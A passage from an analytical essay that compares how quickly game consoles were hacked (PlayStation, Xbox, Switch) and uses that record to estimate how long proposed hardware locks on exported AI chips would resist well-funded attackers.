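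Price, sales or design could still matter. If the true correlation were 0.4, a sample of sixteen consoles would reach the significance threshold only about one time in three. There have been too few consoles for this kind of test to reliably detect anything but a very strong effect.

### PlayStation 4 and Xbox One

Comparing two similar consoles gives better evidence, because it holds some of the possible causes fixed. The PlayStation 4 and the Xbox One went on sale a week apart in November 2013, and both had AMD main chips with the same type of processor core. Hackers had the same tools for both, and owners had the same physical access. Hackers broke the PlayStation 4's system after 25½ months and the Xbox One's after 148, almost six times as long.

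This comparison therefore rules out physical access as the explanation for the gap. Hackers got into the PlayStation 4 through its web browser, without opening the case. AMD's processor cores are also unlikely to explain the gap. That leaves the other differences between the Sony and Microsoft consoles, including their security design, operating systems and appeal to hackers. Sony, for example, based its system on FreeBSD, an operating system whose code anyone can study.

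The PlayStation 4 did have more appeal. It sold about twice as many units and, as Digital Trends noted, had many more exclusive games.

A difference between just two consoles could also easily be due to luck. If both face the same constant risk of being broken, the chance that one lasts at least r times as long as the other is 2/(1 + r), which is 29% for r = 5.8. The comparison with all the other consoles is stronger evidence against luck.

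A usable kernel exploit led to copied games within weeks on the PlayStation 4, but the Xbox One's 2024 kernel exploit did not. Differing interest in the two consoles can't explain this, because the number of people looking for a flaw can affect when somebody finds it but not what it lets them do. On this point, the evidence fairly clearly supports Microsoft's design as the explanation.

The timing of the first break is harder to explain. TweakTown writes that "numerous attempts" on the console's protections failed over the decade, which would point to the design, but it names no attempts and gives no number. Demand for copied Xbox games was also weaker from the start, so that could explain the timing too.

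### PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series

Sony and Microsoft launched their next consoles two days apart in November 2020, both again using AMD chips. Hackers broke the PlayStation 5's kernel after 23 months, while the Xbox Series has gone 73 months so far without a break.

This result matches the earlier one but adds less evidence than it seems to. Two consoles with equal risk would differ by this factor almost half the time. The pair is also not independent of the earlier one, because each company carried over its reputation among hackers and much of its security design. The difference in incentives has also grown. Sony has shipped about 100 million PlayStation 5s, roughly three times the estimates for the Xbox Series. Microsoft offered developer mode on the new Xbox from the beginning and now routinely sells its own games on PC.

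The PlayStation 5 is useful mainly for comparison with the PlayStation 4, since Sony made both and both were popular. The PlayStation 5's hypervisor delayed copied games by some months after the first kernel exploit, but they still appeared 2½ to 3 years after launch, compared with 4 years and 2 months for the PlayStation 4. Attackers could get around the hypervisor, so it did not make up for a steady supply of kernel flaws.

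### Early and revised Switch consoles

The Nintendo Switch comes closest to holding interest constant. Nintendo sold the same console with the same games to the same kind of customer, first with a processor that had a serious mistake in its boot ROM and later with a revised processor that did not.

Demand for a hack was strong throughout. fail0verflow said it published the original flaw partly because it feared a "piracy modchip team might make the first move". The original console had its root break after 11 months, and modchips for the revised one were on sale about a year after its launch. The revised console, with the flaw removed, therefore lasted about as long as the original.

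The revised hardware did make the Switch harder for each owner to hack. An early Switch needed a USB cable and a way to put it into recovery mode, whereas a revised one needed a circuit board and difficult soldering. That added difficulty was permanent, but the better hardware delayed the break by only a year, at least against a commercial team with a proven market.

Attackers had a head start on the revised console, however, because it ran nearly the same software as the original Switch, which hackers had been able to decrypt and read since 2018. An entirely new console with an equally good chip might have lasted longer. Nintendo also changed only one part of the design, so comparing the two models shows how much fixing a boot ROM helps but little about the Xbox One's many layers of security.

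Nintendo made both the Wii U and the Switch, but the Switch has sold more than eleven times as many units. Hackers broke the Wii U's system after 13 months, having done most of the work within the first 30 days, and broke the Switch's after 10 months. If hackers' interest depended on sales, the Wii U should have lasted far longer. Interest may still matter, but a commercial failure can attract the few people who like taking consoles apart as much as a success does.

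### How long the work took once someone began

The time to a break is the wait until somebody starts the attack that eventually works, plus the time that attack takes. Lack of interest should lengthen the wait, and good design should lengthen the attack. Hackers have said enough about four consoles to roughly estimate each part.

| Console | Age when the successful attack began | Length of the work | What it took over |
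|---|---|---|---|
| Wii U | Around launch | About 30 days for most of it | Main and security processors |
| PlayStation 3 | 3 years 1 month | 5 weeks | Hypervisor |
| Switch 2 | About 16 months | About 2 weeks, with an AI agent | Some system services, not the kernel |
| Xbox One | About 10 years | About 2 years | Boot ROM and everything above it |

The PlayStation 3 and the Xbox One are the closest match, since one person attacked each with fault injection. George Hotz needed five weeks and Markus Gaasedelen about two years, roughly twenty times as long. Some of the difference is personal, because Gaasedelen was new to glitching and may not have worked on it full time. Hotz could also run his own programs under Linux, which Sony had allowed. But Gaasedelen spent much of his time getting past defences that the PlayStation 3 did not have, such as random delays and missing status codes. This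 is good evidence that Microsoft made its console much harder to break.

The same row of the table is also the best evidence for the interest view. About ten of the Xbox One's twelve unbroken years had passed before the successful attack began. If someone with Gaasedelen's persistence had started at launch and taken as long as he did, the console would have been broken in early 2016, a few weeks after the PlayStation 4. An attack begun in 2013 might have taken longer, though, because Gaasedelen had AI help in writing his emulators and could learn from another decade of published work on glitching.

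It seems most likely that strong design and low interest each increased the other's effect. If a console takes five weeks to break, someone will do it in their spare time out of curiosity, even if few people care about it, as happened with the Wii U. A console that takes two years needs someone unusually committed, and if there is little to gain, it may be a long time before such a person tries. Neither strong design nor a lack of interest alone has given any console a record like the Xbox One's. The revised Switch, for example, had a much better boot ROM but eager attackers, and it lasted a year.

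The biggest gap in this evidence is failed attacks, because the table lists only successful ones and hackers rarely write about months of work that led nowhere. On the PlayStation 3, others had been attacking the hypervisor for years before Hotz started, so hackers were at work for much of the 3 years and 1 month before the first break. Most of the Xbox One's ten-year wait should be credited to its design if, for example, five capable teams each spent a year on it before 2024 and gave up, but to indifference if nobody seriously tried.

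### Evidence that would separate the views

The most direct test would be to pay a capable team to attack a console that hackers have neglected. The Xbox Series is the obvious choice because it has had no breaks so far, and the design and interest explanations predict different results from a serious attempt.

One team would not be enough. Suppose the interest view is right and the Xbox Series, with proper attention, would be broken at the usual rate of 0.53 times a year. A team giving it that attention for two years would still have a 35% chance of finding nothing. The chance that three independent teams would all fail in two years is 4%, so that result would be good evidence against the interest view. An early success would be harder to interpret unless the same teams also spent time on a PlayStation 5 and reported how many hours each console took.

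Semiconductor Engineering argues that chip makers should do this sort of testing anyway, since resistance to physical attacks "must be validated, not assumed". Console makers may well have such results already. If Microsoft published how long hired testers had spent on the Xbox Series and how far they got, outsiders would learn more than they would from another few years without a public break.

Trying Gaasedelen's attack on the Xbox One S would take less work. Hackers have about as little reason to attack it as they had to attack the 2013 model, and much of what Gaasedelen learned should carry over, but the One S has better protection against glitches. If a comparable effort fails, the later hardware explains why the One S has gone unbroken for ten years.

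AI agents could make such comparisons easier, because the same agent can attack several consoles with the same budget. Sammy Hajhamid's rig already had OpenAI's Codex working on an original Switch and a Switch 2 side by side. An agent's skill would still depend on how much people had written about each console, but using one agent would remove the differences in talent and enthusiasm that make human attempts hard to compare.

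The Switch 2 may serve as a natural experiment. It is popular, it has no official outlet for homebrew, and hackers are clearly working on it, so lack of interest would be a poor explanation if it stayed unbroken for long. It also has a strong design. A commenter on Hacker News writes that the recovery software on Nvidia's modern chips is written in SPARK, a programming language that allows mathematical proofs about the code. The same commenter reports that a programmer who has twice rewritten the Switch's kernel considers the original kernel free of security bugs. Another commenter predicted that the console would be broken in about a year.

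The survival curve gives a baseline for judging these forecasts. Among consoles still unbroken at 18 months, half had been broken by 38 months and three quarters by 55. The Switch 2 will reach those ages in August 2028 and January 2030. If its kernel is still intact in 2030 despite constant attention from hackers, that will be better evidence for the design explanation than the Xbox One's record.

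## What the console record says about locks on AI chips

Some policy researchers and lawmakers want to put locks on AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China since 2022, but smugglers keep getting them in. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips reached China this way in 2024 and 2025. A lock inside the chip would keep working after the chip was sold. Its designers would face the same problem as console makers, because the person attacking the lock may own the chip.

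### What the chip would enforce

These locks are hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features that verify or limit how a chip is used. One of the best-known proposals is in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Every high-performance AI chip would contain a security module that stops the chip from working unless it has current firmware and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would regularly renew this licence, a kind of digital key. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still described the plan as a proposal.

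A licence can also set a usage limit, so that the chip needs a new licence after a certain amount of work. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, explain how to stop owners from cheating. The issuer signs each licence, so owners can't write their own. Each licence has a higher number than the last, so old ones can't be reused, and names a single chip, so it can't unlock others. Console makers use much the same defences: signatures, fuses that count updates, and keys unique to each console.

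A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so the chip is at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond it takes to answer, or 500 kilometres if it answers in 5 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't speed the answer up to make the chip seem nearer.

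The chip proves its identity with a secret key. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone who holds the chip could extract this key. A computer near the approved site could then answer location checks for a chip in another country. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware fingerprint instead, and their prototype identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

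Location checks are the closest of these ideas to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect diversion within a year of the bill's enactment. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department could choose location checks, on-site audits or another option, and in mid-November negotiators were working the bill into annual defence legislation.

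The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Both statements are about whether companies can build the checks, not whether the checks would survive an owner who wants to defeat them.

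### The dispute over how long they would hold

CNAS thinks that chips already on the market have much of what a lock needs. For example, iPhones block unauthorised apps, and Google remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But CNAS warns that companies don't usually design commercial versions of this technology to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to add adequate protection.

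CNAS's best example is the iPhone. People often jailbroke iPhones in the early and mid-2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have missed several years of updates, according to a passage from CNAS's report quoted in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). A follow-up by CNAS (2024) calls Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, highly reliable.

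Rohlf (2024) accepts that the Secure Enclave has largely held up but doubts that its example applies to AI chips. He argues that a country trying to escape export controls will invest far more than anyone has spent on jailbreaking a phone, so designers should assume that attackers will find and use any flaw. He also thinks the cost of an attack must rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. If every chip has the same software bug, one exploit works on all of them, whereas attackers who need special equipment to extract a different key from each chip have to pay for each extraction. In the terms used for consoles, he wants a high replication cost as well as a high discovery cost.

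Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic. They interviewed 18 experts and concluded that, without a major effort, locks built into AI chips will probably have design flaws that nobody can repair and that let owners get around them. They give several examples of poor security in commercial hardware:

- In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification.
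- Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind.
- One expert told them that whenever security researchers had got hold of a dedicated security module, they had managed to break it.

They also note that Nvidia's chips run their security functions on a processor that does other jobs too, and that chip companies are reluctant to give up performance for security. They still think existing mechanisms might be secure enough, but they would prefer to monitor AI chips with separate devices that engineers can design purely for security.

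Part of the disagreement is about who the attacker is. O'Gara and colleagues use three levels that CNAS introduced: attackers who spend little and are very afraid of getting caught, those who will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden, and the most dangerous, who spend heavily and don't care who knows. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, instead groups attackers into companies, well-funded private groups and states. He accepts that a state's laboratory could open and alter individual chips but thinks that doing this to thousands of them would cost too much. So he would settle for chips on which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, much as nuclear inspectors do not need to make cheating impossible.

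*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes add-on security hardware that would resist tampering even by states. Current products fall far short of that. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), confidential computing, the technology that now shields data inside a running chip, was not built to withstand sustained attack by highly capable adversaries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of tamper-proof AI chips as medium and estimates that they would take one to five years to build. The console record is more useful for estimating how long their locks would last.

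### Thousands of locks on one chip

The most ambitious design is in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025). A defender normally has to stop every attack, while an attacker needs only one to succeed. Petrie tries to reverse this by placing thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling something the chip needs to work, such as the routing of data.

Each block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, usually through the chip's owner. The authority signs the number and sends it back as the licence. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would then take up fewer than 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's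 H100 chip, or under 0.5%.

Petrie argues that glitching thousands of separate circuits would be impractical. That depends on whether the attacker can keep partial successes. Suppose each voltage dip has a 1% chance of opening any given block, similar to the odds for each glitch in the Xbox One attack. If all 10,000 blocks had to open in the same attempt, the chance would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, which is effectively zero. But if a block stays open while the attacker works on the others, the average number of attempts needed to open all of them is about

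(ln 10,000 + 0.58) / 0.01 ≈ 980

An automatic circuit could make that many in minutes. Petrie proposes adding detectors that cancel a block's allowance when they sense a glitch. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for such detectors and the other protections a block needs. If he is right, the extra area still seems acceptable, since blocks five times as large would take up 2.5% of the chip.

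Ten thousand blocks also don't help if they all contain the same mistake, as every early Wii's signature check did. Petrie therefore suggests putting several different block designs on each chip.

The authority's signing key is another risk. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, the type of signature Sony used on the PlayStation 3, where reusing a random number exposed the company's private key. In one of Petrie's examples, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each need two licences per block per day, so the authority would have to produce 2 billion signatures a day without reusing a random number.

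### Whether consoles are a fair guide

Consoles and AI chips are similar targets. In both cases, the owner has a device that contains the secrets and has to keep working. Petrie's list of likely attacks includes glitching, probing for keys and reusing old permissions, all of which appear in the console record. Some of the technology is also related. According to Help Net Security's *Inside console security*, AMD's security processor grew partly out of a unit in the Xbox One and PlayStation 4. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made the Switch processor whose boot ROM had a severe flaw.

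A lock on an AI chip is harder to defend than a console in one respect, because customers buy the chips to run their own programs. Attackers can therefore run their own code from the start, which console hackers often need months to achieve. They begin roughly where George Hotz did on the PlayStation 3, when Sony let him run Linux. The lock is easier to defend in another respect, because a licence check has a much simpler task than a console's security. It doesn't have to judge which programs are allowed, or defend the web browsers, saved games and old compatibility modes through which hackers got into many consoles.

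AI chips also differ physically from console chips. Petrie notes that the features on advanced AI chips are smaller than most common circuit-editing tools can resolve, which should make physical tampering harder than on the Xbox One. But AI chips give off hundreds of watts of heat, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that a protective enclosure would have to let that heat out without giving attackers a way in. Most research on tamper protection has been about small, low-power devices such as smart cards.

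The table compares the circumstances of an attack. The price and shipment figures for AI chips come from Baker and colleagues, and the budget and lifetime figures come from Petrie.

| | Game console | AI chip | Effect on time to a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit | $150–600 | about $30,000 | shorter |
| Number of units | about 10–160 million per console | nearly 4 million from Nvidia in 2023 | little |
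| Attackers' budget | usually a few people's spare time | $1 billion, or a state | shorter |
| Custody | owner's home | data centre, possibly with inspections | longer if inspected |
| Updates | owner can refuse them and stay offline | chip could stop without them | longer, unless the break is secret |
| Useful life | on sale for about 7 years | about 5 years | none, but sets how long the lock must last |
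| One private break | little harm until someone publishes it | may be all the attacker needs | shorter |

**Price and budget.** A modchip maker with a one-in-five chance of success could justify spending roughly $200,000 on a search. Someone holding 10,000 smuggled chips that won't run without a licence has $300 million at stake, so at the same odds they could justify

0.2 × 10,000 × $30,000 = $60 million

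The market for smuggled chips is large. Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* mentions reports that Chinese companies obtained more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in three months.

The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret $1 billion project. If a skilled engineer costs $250,000 a year, that would pay for 4,000 years of work, or 2,000 times the two years that Markus Gaasedelen spent on the Xbox One. The money would remove the long wait for someone to become interested, but it wouldn't make the work 2,000 times faster, because many steps have to happen in order.

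**Number of units.** Few hobbyists can afford to experiment on a $30,000 chip, so there would be fewer public breaks than for consoles. But a state's team wouldn't need public breaks. Console sales had almost no relation to the time to a break, so the estimate below makes no adjustment for the number of units.

Unlocked chips are a bigger problem. Rohlf points out that attackers will simply use them if they are powerful enough, and millions are already in service. Customers who distrust the locks may also turn to other suppliers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor security risks" in a chip made for their market, and suggests that such suspicions could help foreign competitors.

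**Custody and inspection.** Nobody visits people's homes to check their consoles, but inspectors can visit a data centre. Suppose the owner has altered 1% of the chips at a site, and the inspectors examine 300 chosen at random. The chance that they find at least one altered chip is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Inspections work only if the authorities know where the chips are, tampering leaves a visible mark, and the inspectors see the real chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that after shipping servers to China, the men showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers, while one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Rehman complains that the Chip Security Act calls only for "periodic" audits, when short-notice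 or random ones would be much harder to prepare for.

Console owners could often keep a console vulnerable by refusing to update it. Under CNAS's plan, a chip would need a new licence every few days and could be made to update before receiving one, which would close known flaws much faster. But the maker can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, and attackers who have disabled the licence check no longer need the updates. Updates also wouldn't remove flaws in the silicon, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

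Private breaks came before public ones, by six weeks on the Xbox 360 and about a year on the Wii U. If the drilling attack that Tony Chen described was on an Xbox One, that console was privately broken within six years of launch, less than half the 12 years and 4 months before its first public break. Microsoft could ignore that attack, but the owner of several thousand $30,000 chips might well think it worth drilling into them.

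### An estimate

The following estimate covers the time from the first sale of a new chip design until a well-funded team has a private method of unlocking the chips it holds, assuming nobody inspects them. It starts from 23 months, the median time to a system break on the consoles' survival curve. The multipliers in the table are judgements, and readers can substitute their own.

| Reason for the adjustment | Low | Central | High |
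|---|---|---|---|
| A funded team starts work at launch | ¼ | ½ | 1 |
| The break is private | ⅓ | ⅔ | 1 |
| The lock has a simpler job and may have a better design | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| AI helps attackers find flaws | ¼ | ½ | 1 |
| **All four multiplied** | **1/48** | **⅓** | **6** |
| **Time to a break** | **2 weeks** | **8 months** | **11½ years** |

An early start gets a multiplier of only ½ because many consoles near the median had capable people working on them from the beginning. An early start would have mattered far more on the Xbox One, where about ten years passed before the successful attack began. The high figure for design is based on the Xbox One, which lasted almost six times as long as the PlayStation 4. The low figure reflects Baker and colleagues' doubts about the security of current AI chips.

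AI is a reason to expect locks on AI chips to break sooner than the console record suggests. AI helped with both the Switch 2 jailbreak and the Xbox One attack. O'Gara and colleagues report that machine learning has also improved methods for extracting secrets from a chip's power use and other signals. Chip designers can use AI to look for flaws before release, which may cancel out the attackers' advantage, so the high figure is 1. But attackers' tools will improve every year the chip is in use, and its hardware can't change after manufacture.

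The extreme totals in the table assume that all four judgements are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, it is more reasonable to combine them on a logarithmic scale:

spread = e^√(Σ(ln r)²)

Here r is the ratio between the central figure and the low or high one. On the low side every ratio is 2, which gives a spread of 4. On the high side the ratios are 2, 1.5, 3 and 2, which gives a spread of 4.6. Dividing the central estimate by 4 and multiplying it by 4.6 gives a range from about 2 months to 3 years.

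A good licence check would arguably be more like a boot ROM than an operating system, and the median time to a root break was 7 years. The multiplier for a simpler job doesn't apply, because a boot ROM's job is already simple. The central figures for the other three multipliers reduce the 7 years to 14 months, which is within the same range.

Petrie assumes that a chip needs licences for five years. If the maker sells the same design for two years, the last chips will still be in use seven years after the first sale. With the central multiplier of ⅓, lasting five years would be as hard for a chip lock as lasting 15 years was for a console, and every console with a system break was broken sooner than that. At the more favourable end of the range, it would be as hard as lasting about 39 months, a point at which 26% of consoles were still unbroken. So a lock on uninspected chips would probably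 fail well within their useful life, though there is a real chance that an exceptionally good one would not.

New designs could help, since attackers would have to repeat some of their work for each one. The revised Switch lasted about a year even though hackers already knew its software well. If designers improved the lock with every generation of chips and each version held for about a year, the newest and most valuable chips would usually be protected. But after the 18 months to 4 years of development, locked chips would take another 4 years to become sufficiently widespread, according to an estimate Ansari cites. The first design might well be broken before then.

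### What an attack would cost per chip

The first break doesn't end a lock's usefulness if attackers still have to break each chip separately. Microsoft wanted hacking an Xbox One to cost each owner about $600, which would be 2% of the price of an AI chip.

Rohlf's requirement that costs rise with the number of chips is therefore necessary but not sufficient. If a technician paid $100 an hour took four hours to unlock each chip, the cost would rise in proportion, but unlocking 10,000 chips would still cost only $4 million, a little over 1% of their value. The work would have to take 300 hours per chip to cost as much as the chip itself. Altering thousands of Petrie's blocks one by one might take that long, but the finished Xbox One attack would not, since it needs roughly a few soldered wires and a cheap microcontroller.

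Another way to raise the cost of an attack is to have the chip damage itself when someone tampers with it. If an attack destroys one chip in five, the attacker loses $7,500 in hardware for every chip that works afterwards. If it destroys half of them, the loss is $30,000. O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that erase their own keys, blow their fuses or burn out their circuits with a thin layer of explosive-like material. The drawback is false alarms. If one chip in a thousand wrongly destroyed itself each year, a cluster of 10,000 would lose ten chips, worth $300,000, and each failure could interrupt the work of the others.

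Location checks can tolerate more breaks than licences can, because they are meant to produce leads for investigators. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even when evasion remains possible. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion. It favours location checks backed by physical inspections, but warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention. A smuggler who has to extract a key from every chip also leaves more equipment, staff and ruined chips for investigators to find.

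Testing the security of AI chips directly would be much better than extrapolating from consoles. CNAS recommended a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's chips. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that Nvidia had no reward programme for reported flaws, and that companies with such programmes rarely offered more than $100,000 even for the most serious hardware flaws. A smuggler with 10,000 locked chips could justify spending $60 million to unlock them, 600 times as much.
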